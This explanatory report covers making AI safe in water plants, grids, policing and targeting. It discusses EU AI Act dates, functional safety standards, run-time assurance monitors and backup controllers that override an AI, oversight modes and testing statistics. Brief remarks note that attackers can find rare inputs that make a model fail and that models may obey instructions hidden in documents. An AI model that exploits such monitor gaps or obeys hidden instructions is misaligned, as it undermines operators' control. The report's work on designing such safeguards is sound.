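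Pendleton and colleagues argue that utilities and governments should make AI in infrastructure resilient before it spreads further. They expect problems to be difficult and prohibitively expensive to fix once companies have built their operations around particular AI models. Investors are now putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI, so there is money and momentum to add safeguards despite the extra cost, but Pendleton and colleagues think this opportunity will be brief.

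The argument builds on their 2024 warning about the risks of concentrating essential systems in a few huge cloud companies, which they see later outages as confirming. AI investment is also concentrated in a handful of companies. The SANS survey gives some support to their concern about AI replacing staff, since human operators noticed 20% of the reported cyber incidents.

Experience with old equipment supports the point about cost. The security consultant John Strand, quoted in The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security* (2026), thinks the OT Cyber Coalition's recommendations are good advice that industry needed 15 or 20 years ago. Many plants depend on decades-old equipment that they can't easily replace or even isolate, and such reports rarely give them a realistic way to improve. This is a fair criticism of advice about existing machinery, and a good reason to set requirements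 for AI before it also becomes hard to replace.

Some objections to acting early are sensible. AI is changing so fast that detailed rules could be out of date before most utilities have bought any. Delaying deployment can also do harm, if a model would have prevented outages or found a leak. And if few companies have robust AI deployments, there may be more time to act than Pendleton and colleagues believe.

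These objections are weakest against measures that would be useful whatever kind of AI is in use in five years, such as keeping the old controller, logging inputs and outputs, and insisting on an off switch. The argument about timing is most convincing for these measures because they are cheap to include at purchase and expensive to add later.

### What the EU AI Act covers, and when

The European Union regulated AI early but has since postponed much of what it planned. Its AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk, banning some, placing strict duties on *high-risk* systems and requiring less of the rest.

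The model that sets the chlorine dose would very probably count as a safety component, and therefore as high-risk, because its failure could endanger health. The advisory version is more debatable, because an operator makes the final choice. Sharma and Pursiainen list the duties that come with the high-risk label, including documentation, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. Where relevant, the system must also have built-in limits that it cannot override, such as a maximum dose set in the pump's controller.

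The EU's AI Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public places except for narrow purposes, such as finding a kidnapped person, preventing a terrorist attack or locating a suspect in a serious crime. Even then, police normally need approval from a court or an independent authority. London's routine deployments would have to meet these conditions if Britain were still in the EU.

The Act classes many other police systems as high-risk, including software that searches recorded images for a face. For these searches, it forbids police from basing a decision that harms someone solely on the match. A force could meet that rule with a photo line-up, which may only repeat the software's mistake. The Act also requires two qualified people to confirm a biometric identification before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can exempt the police. If both people look only at the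 same photos, the second may repeat the first's mistake.

The Act does not cover AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A European version of Maven would therefore be exempt from its rules on documentation and oversight. If a police force used the same software to look for suspects, the Act would apply to that use.

In July 2026, the EU delayed the AI Act's main high-risk duties through amendments known as the AI Omnibus. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amendments took effect on 27 July, just before those duties were due to start on 2 August. The delay covers both law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to National Law Review.

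| Use of AI | Treatment | Date |
|---|---|---|
| **Live facial recognition by police in public places** | Banned, with narrow exceptions | Since February 2025 |
| **Stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in infrastructure and law enforcement** | Strict duties | From 2 December 2027 |
| **High-risk AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as machinery** | Strict duties | From 2 August 2028 |
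| **Exclusively military, defence or national security uses** | Outside the Act | No date |

The postponement gives companies and regulators 16 more months to prepare for the rules on stand-alone systems. It also extends the period in which a utility can install a safety component without meeting those rules.

Some of those systems may stay outside the rules for much longer. The Act has a grace period for high-risk systems already on the market, and the amendments clarify its scope, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. In general, these systems come under the high-risk duties only if their design changes significantly after the start date. A water company that installs a dosing model in 2027 might therefore run it for years under lighter rules. How long will depend largely on whether regulators treat retraining as a significant change, since a model that isn't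 retrained is likely to drift.

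## Engineering that keeps an AI error from becoming an accident

Safety engineers assume that every sensor, valve, program and operator will fail at some point, and they design the plant so that one failure does little harm. This approach suits AI because nobody can promise that a trained model will never give a dangerous output.

IEC 61508, the functional safety standard, ranks three ways to reduce a risk. Designers should first remove the hazard, for example by storing less chlorine on site. If that isn't enough, they should add guards and protective devices, and lastly warnings to users.

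The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Indian edition of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, applies the same thinking to AI. According to the report, a system that stays safe when a component fails is preferable to one that depends only on better AI.

### Protection layers and their arithmetic

A *protection layer* is anything that can stop an error before it does harm. Examples include a human reviewer and an automatic *trip*, which shuts equipment down when a reading crosses a limit.

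Suppose an AI system that runs a boiler issues one unsafe command a year. A reviewer misses one in ten of these commands, and a pressure trip fails one time in 100. If the two fail independently, the number of accidents a year is:

1 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000

That is one accident per 1,000 years on average. But suppose a corrupted pressure sensor caused the unsafe command and the trip reads the same sensor. The trip then fails whenever the plant needs it. With only the reviewer left to catch the error, the plant has an accident every ten years. If the reviewer also relies on that sensor, the plant has an accident every year.

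Many real plants will fall between these extremes. The table assumes that the reviewer still catches nine in ten errors.

| Share of unsafe commands in which the trip's sensor is also wrong | Chance that the trip fails | Average time between accidents |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 1% | 1,000 years |
| **5%** | About 6% | About 170 years |
| **20%** | About 21% | About 50 years |
| **All** | 100% | 10 years |

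A shared fault in one case out of 20 makes accidents six times as frequent. A second pressure sensor, wired only to the trip, might therefore improve safety more than a better model would.

IEC 61508 grades protective functions by *safety integrity level* (SIL). Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) give the usual figures in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. A SIL 1 function fails 1% to 10% of the times it has to act, and each higher level divides that range by ten, down to 0.001% to 0.01% for SIL 4. The boiler's trip is on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2. A SIL 3 trip with an independent sensor would make accidents at least ten times rarer, but one that read the corrupted sensor would not reduce them.

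Whether one accident per 1,000 years is acceptable is partly for society to decide. Khlaaf and Myers West cite Chauncey Starr, an engineer who pioneered risk analysis for nuclear power and recommended an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people exposed. If each boiler accident had a one in ten chance of killing a particular worker, that worker's annual risk would be 1 in 10,000, which is Starr's limit. With the shared sensor, the risk would be 1 in 100.

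AI can also provide some of the layers, for instance when several models vote on an answer. TR 5469 suggests making such models differ in their training data, development teams, hardware and sensors, so they are less likely to make the same mistake. Engineers have many ways to measure how different two models are, but none conclusively shows whether the models will fail together.

### Limits the AI cannot override

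The simplest protection is a fixed limit in a separate controller, such as the maximum dose in the pump of the hypothetical water plant.

Choosing the limit is difficult. A loose limit permits some harmful doses, but TR 5469 warns that a tight one can leave the AI doing little more than imitating the limiter, so the plant gains nothing from using the AI.

Fixed limits also work poorly for anything with momentum. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not yet broken the rule against hitting the wall, but no driver could stop in time. A useful limit has to take effect while the car can still stop.

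For a software agent, the equivalent of a fixed limit is a restriction on its permissions. Thapa and colleagues recommend *bounded deployment*, in which an assistant has narrow permissions, works in isolation from other systems and needs human approval for some actions. They also want operators to be able to undo its changes, which works well for a database setting but can't bring back water that has already left the plant.

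### Handing control to a simpler controller

*Run time assurance* deals with momentum by looking ahead. The design has three parts: a main controller, which may be an AI system or a person, a monitor, and a simple backup controller. They repeat the same steps many times a second:

1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor calculates whether the backup could still bring the system to safety after that command.
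3. If it could, the command goes through. If not, the backup changes the command or takes over.

Engineers need to verify the monitor and the backup thoroughly, but can hold the main controller to a lower standard. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers don't have to repeat this work when the main controller changes. This is a large advantage when the main controller is an AI model, because suppliers update these models often and nobody can fully verify them.

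The US Air Force has used this design on F-16 fighters since 2014, with a human pilot as the main controller. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the aircraft's position and velocity with a digital map of the terrain. If it predicts a crash, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up (Doby, 2014, *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives*).

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, flying nearby, ordered the student three times over the radio to recover. At about the third call, the aircraft's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took control and recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The cockpit had also issued warnings to pull up, but warnings alone would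 have failed because the pilot was unconscious.

*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from AFRL, the Air Force laboratory that helped develop the system, credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Both organisations have reason to praise their own product, but the individual cases are persuasive because an unconscious pilot in a steep dive has few other ways to survive. AFRL also estimates that ground collisions cause 75% of F-16 fatalities and that the system can prevent 98% of them. A list of successful rescues can't confirm the 98% figure, because it leaves out the crashes the system failed to prevent.

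Pilots resisted the system at first because they did not want to give up control and feared nuisance alerts, according to the Service to America Medals, an awards programme for US government staff. In response, the designers made the system wait until the last instant before acting, so it rarely interferes with deliberate low flying. Pilots can also override it.

AFRL explains that Auto GCAS relies on satellite positioning and the terrain map. The pilot's displays share this dependence, so a spoofed position or an out-of-date map could cause errors in both at once.

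Ground collision is also an unusually easy hazard to guard against, because the danger is obvious, the physics is well understood, and one manoeuvre nearly always helps. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several limits at once, including altitude, g-force and the edge of a permitted area. The software blends the pilot's command with the backup's, because switching abruptly to the backup could ruin a mission. The blend depends on a number, λ, which rises from 0 (full pilot control) towards 1 (full backup control) as the aircraft approaches a limit.

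Suppose an aircraft must stay above 2,000 feet. It is diving through 3,000 feet, and the software calculates that an immediate pull-up would lose 400 feet of altitude. The lowest point would be 2,600 feet, so the pilot keeps control. If the aircraft were diving faster and the pull-up needed 950 feet, the margin would be 50 feet, and the software would already be adding some of the backup's command to the pilot's.

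The researchers tested the software on a modified F-16, the X-62A, in 14 scenarios over five flights. It kept the aircraft within every limit, even when the pilot deliberately tried to exceed them. A human pilot flew these tests, so they don't show how the software would cope with an AI pilot. Bailey (2026) reports that AI flew the X-62A in simulated close combat against a human-piloted F-16 in 2023 and 2024 and has since carried out intercepts. A related programme tested safety rules for autonomous flight.

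The guarantees behind these systems come from a mathematical model of the aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantees no longer hold if the real aircraft departs significantly from the model, as it might with a damaged wing. Engineers can allow for some uncertainty by setting more cautious limits, but the systems then step in more often.

A water plant is easier to protect than a jet in this respect. In the chlorine example, the concentration in the tank starts to fall as soon as a simple controller restores the normal dose. The monitor only has to detect the problem, which it can do if it reads the outlet sensor rather than the dirty one near the pump.

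### Fallback and the four oversight modes

Some systems have no adequate automatic backup, so people must take over. TR 5469 also mentions switching off the power, which is safe for a conveyor belt but not for an aircraft. The stopped taxis in Wuhan show that it can also be dangerous on a busy road.

Operators can return to manual control only if they have enough time and staff who still have the skill. CISA and its partners advise operators to add the new ways an AI can fail to their existing safety procedures, along with steps for bypassing or replacing it. A plant should therefore have instructions for when a dosing model is running normally but giving wrong answers, as well as for when it has crashed.

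Sharma and Pursiainen propose four ways to divide control between people and AI in infrastructure. The last column of the table adds what each one needs to work.

| Mode | What people do | Where they would use it | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fully automated** | Set it up, then stay out of routine decisions | Balancing a grid within milliseconds | Automatic limits and a tested backup |
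| **Human on the loop** | Watch and step in | Predictive maintenance and steady operation | An alarm that does not rely on the AI, and time to act |
| **Human in the loop** | Approve each important action | Restoring service after a failure | Information that the AI did not supply |
| **Human in command** | Set goals, limits and rules for escalation | Crises and disaster recovery | Managers who can change the limits quickly |

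They treat the modes as complementary. A grid operator might let the system stabilise voltage by itself but have a person approve each reconnection, and might change modes as a storm approaches. Changing modes creates its own risk, because the person overseeing the system may think it is waiting for approval when it is acting by itself. That is roughly what happened when a Patriot battery shot down the F-18 in 2003.

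The scheme also shows why the amount of human involvement is a poor measure of safety. Sharma and Pursiainen would fully automate even the job of stopping a cascade of electrical failures, so safety there would depend entirely on the engineering.

### What testing can show

Engineers can also try to prove that the AI rarely fails. Suppose it fails with probability *p* on each trial. The chance of *n* clean trials in a row is:

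(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ *e*^(−*np*)

If a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials falls to about 5% when *np* is 3. So after *n* such trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, which is the rule used for Yokogawa's 35-day trial. Showing with the same confidence that a system fails less than once in 100,000 uses takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the total needed rises to about 474,000.

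According to the Air Force's Air Combat Command, testers of Auto GCAS recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. If those trials were independent and typical of real emergencies, the failure rate is probably below 1 in 560. That is good for a system that acts only in an emergency, but far from enough for one that must work continuously.

Commercial aviation sets a much stricter standard. Hobbs and colleagues explain that manufacturers must guard against any failure more likely than about once in a billion flight hours. One aircraft would have to fly for more than 340,000 years to demonstrate that rate by testing alone.

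Layered safeguards make it more practical to demonstrate a very low failure rate. It takes about 300 trials without a failure to show that a reviewer or monitor misses fewer than 1 error in 100, and about 3,000 to show that an automatic safety trip fails less than once in 1,000. If the two layers fail independently, fewer than 1 error in 100,000 would get past both, and showing this takes about 3,300 trials instead of 300,000. But testing each layer separately can't show that they fail independently.

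The trials must also resemble real use. If floods affect the river on one day in 1,000, a random set of 300,000 trials would include only about 300 floods. A perfect score would support a failure rate no higher than 1 in 100,000 overall, but only 1 in 100 during floods, when the town may need the plant most. TR 5469 suggests testing rare, dangerous events more often than they occur. Engineers should then report those results separately so that the many easy cases don't hide them.

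A model update weakens the evidence because the clean trials were run on the old version. A supplier that released a new model every month would need about 10,000 clean trials a day to keep supporting the claim of 1 in 100,000. Repeating old tests can show that an update still handles familiar cases, but not that it has no new rare failures. Models that keep learning after installation are even harder to test, since their behaviour changes after engineers have tested it.

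Attackers also undermine the inference because the formula assumes that dangerous inputs turn up by chance. If one input in a million makes a model fail, ordinary users may never meet it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time. The researchers made one defence against the drone-deceiving umbrella almost useless by adapting the umbrella's pattern.

### Functional safety standards for AI

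IEC 61508 covers the whole life of a safety system, from the first study of hazards to maintenance. Other standards adapt it to particular industries, including process plants and cars. The current edition dates from 2010. Genorma's catalogue entry *IEC 61508-1 ED3* shows that voting on the first part of a new edition closed on 13 November 2026. The 61508 Association expects the edition to appear in early 2027, according to its *What is IEC 61508?*

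TR 5469 offers a way to decide how AI fits into this framework, based on where the AI is used in the system and how well existing methods can check it. The examples in the table come from the hypothetical water plant.

| Usage level | Where the AI sits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **A1** | Inside the safety system, where it can make decisions | A model that closes the outlet valve |
| **A2** | Inside the safety system, without making decisions | A model that looks for faults in the outlet alarm |
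| **B1 and B2** | Only in the tools that engineers use to develop the safety system | A model that helps write the alarm's software |
| **C** | Outside the safety system, but able to affect it indirectly | The dosing model, whose errors make the alarm sound more often |
| **D** | Outside it, with enough separation to have no effect | A model that drafts customers' bills |

The technical report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and check Class I with existing safety standards. Class II needs extra methods, such as more testing. Nobody knew of adequate methods for Class III when the report came out in 2024. According to the report, deep learning models most likely belong in Class II or III. It allows models that keep learning during use only at level D.

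A large language model that decides when to close a safety valve would probably combine level A1 with Class III, for which the report offers no accepted route. The joint guidance also advises against using such models for safety decisions. Using the same model to draft bills would raise no functional safety problem if the plant kept it properly separate.

TR 5469 gives information but sets no requirements, while its successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, will set them. *Artificial intelligence*, from the German standards body DIN, describes a first part with requirements for AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions around AI, and AI used in development. A part with worked examples was still a committee draft when comments closed in April 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, from Serbia's standards institute, ISS.

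The new IEC 61508 will rely on that series. Its draft scope, in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, covers Class I software directly and Class II only in combination with TS 22440. Its only provision for Class III is that the standard's integrity levels can apply to the hardware that runs the software. Companies may therefore soon have a recognised procedure for using some neural networks in safety functions, but still not the most complex ones.

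### The case for established safety testing

Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argue that military and other safety-critical AI should pass the same kind of testing as earlier dangerous technologies. Safety depends on where and how people use a system, so no general test can establish it. Aviation authorities, for example, approve a particular aircraft design under particular requirements. A model's score on puzzles or general knowledge shows little about whether it can select targets safely.

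Khlaaf and Myers West also object to how AI companies use established engineering terms such as *safety case*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for one purpose in one setting. Engineers compare it with a limit on risk that society has already set. Khlaaf and Myers West say AI companies have used the term for looser claims about their models while choosing the acceptable risk themselves. They think elected bodies should decide how many deaths are tolerable, as those bodies largely did for nuclear power.

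The argument about context is convincing. The dosing model, for example, is much more dangerous in a plant with a smaller tank, and no test of the model alone could reveal that.

General evaluations are still useful because they can show that a model is able to help an intruder attack a water company, which matters even if the company uses no AI. A test of a water company's own dosing model would not show this. Khlaaf and Myers West accept that careful safety thinking can improve such evaluations, and object mainly to treating the results as evidence that a system is safe.

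Established methods also have gaps. TR 5469 found no adequate method for Class III technology, so insisting on those methods would keep some models out of safety functions. That may be right for a relief valve, but it is less clearly right for a system such as Maven, which advises staff and may do better or worse than they would without it. Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as a standard because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. But the Colorado child protection trial produced a useful measurement by comparing decisions made with and without AI.

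Nor do good procedures help when organisations may skip them, as US doctrine allows with target vetting.

A bad result on a general test, such as a tendency to obey instructions hidden in documents, is a good reason for a buyer to reject a model, but a model that does well still needs to be tested in the place where it will work.

### When there is no safe state

Much of this engineering depends on having a *safe state* to fall back on, such as a closed valve or level flight. Policing and targeting often lack one. If a missile may be approaching, holding fire can kill people, just as firing at a friendly aircraft can. TR 5469's definition of harm also leaves out much of the harm caused by decisions, such as being wrongly held in a cell overnight.

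Many decisions about people can wait, though. The bank fraud for which police arrested Angela Lipps was already over, and the school at Minab could not move. In such cases, doing nothing until someone has checked comes close to a safe state. Waiting is still a risk, since a real fraudster may offend again, but a delay is easier to put right than a death or five months in jail.

Independence and fixed limits carry over best to policing and defence. For example, targeting software could reject any coordinates on a no-strike list. Run-time assurance carries over badly, because no simple, verified controller can decide whom to arrest. The table lists possible replacements for the safeguards that don't carry over well.

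| In a plant | In policing | In targeting |
|---|---|---|
| **A trip with its own sensor** | Evidence that does not depend on the face match | A recent image or another kind of intelligence |
| **A calibration date on a gauge** | A watchlist entry that lapses unless someone renews it | A target that nobody can approve until an analyst has checked it again |
| **A record of readings and commands** | A log of each search, its result and what officers did next | A log of what the AI contributed and how old the intelligence was |
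| **An emergency stop** | A cancellation that reaches the officers on their way | A person outside the attack plan who can withhold approval |

*Corroboration rules* require a second piece of evidence before anyone acts. Suppose software gives a police force 100 wrong leads a year and detectives reject 90 of them, leaving ten innocent people facing arrest. Checking where each person was at the time might clear nine of the ten. A photo line-up might clear hardly any, because it depends on the same resemblance that produced the wrong lead. A good rule therefore specifies which kinds of evidence count as independent, since two sources could repeat the same mistake.

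*Expiry dates* force someone to look at old records again. Rechecking every record may be impossible, as the slow update of the North Korean target records suggests, but an expired target need not be checked until someone wants to attack it. If each of 1,000 targets on the first day of attacks needed an hour's work, 125 analysts could finish in an eight-hour shift. Renewal has to require new evidence, such as a current photograph, because busy staff will renew records without checking them if a click is enough. Expiry also can't catch a record that was wrong from the start.

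*Audit logs* help people find later errors, although they don't prevent the first one. CISA and its partners recommend recording an AI system's inputs, outputs and times under an identity separate from any human user's. With such a log, the US military could have said whether AI helped select the car in which Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi died. Over time, a police force could also use its logs to count how many wrong leads each check catches, and replace the invented numbers above with its own.

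The *power to stop* must not depend on people relaying messages. An emergency stop in a factory cuts the power directly, but at Kenwood High School armed police still arrived even though three people had cancelled the alert. Cancelling an alert should therefore automatically block or recall the police response, unless someone reports separate evidence of a weapon.

Someone also needs the authority to suspend the whole system. A police force could decide in advance how many wrongful stops it will allow before switching off its cameras pending a review, much as a plant sets a threshold for returning to conventional control. That authority should belong to someone who isn't under pressure for results. Before the Minab strike, the commanders who could have heeded the warnings about old intelligence were also rushing to supply targets.
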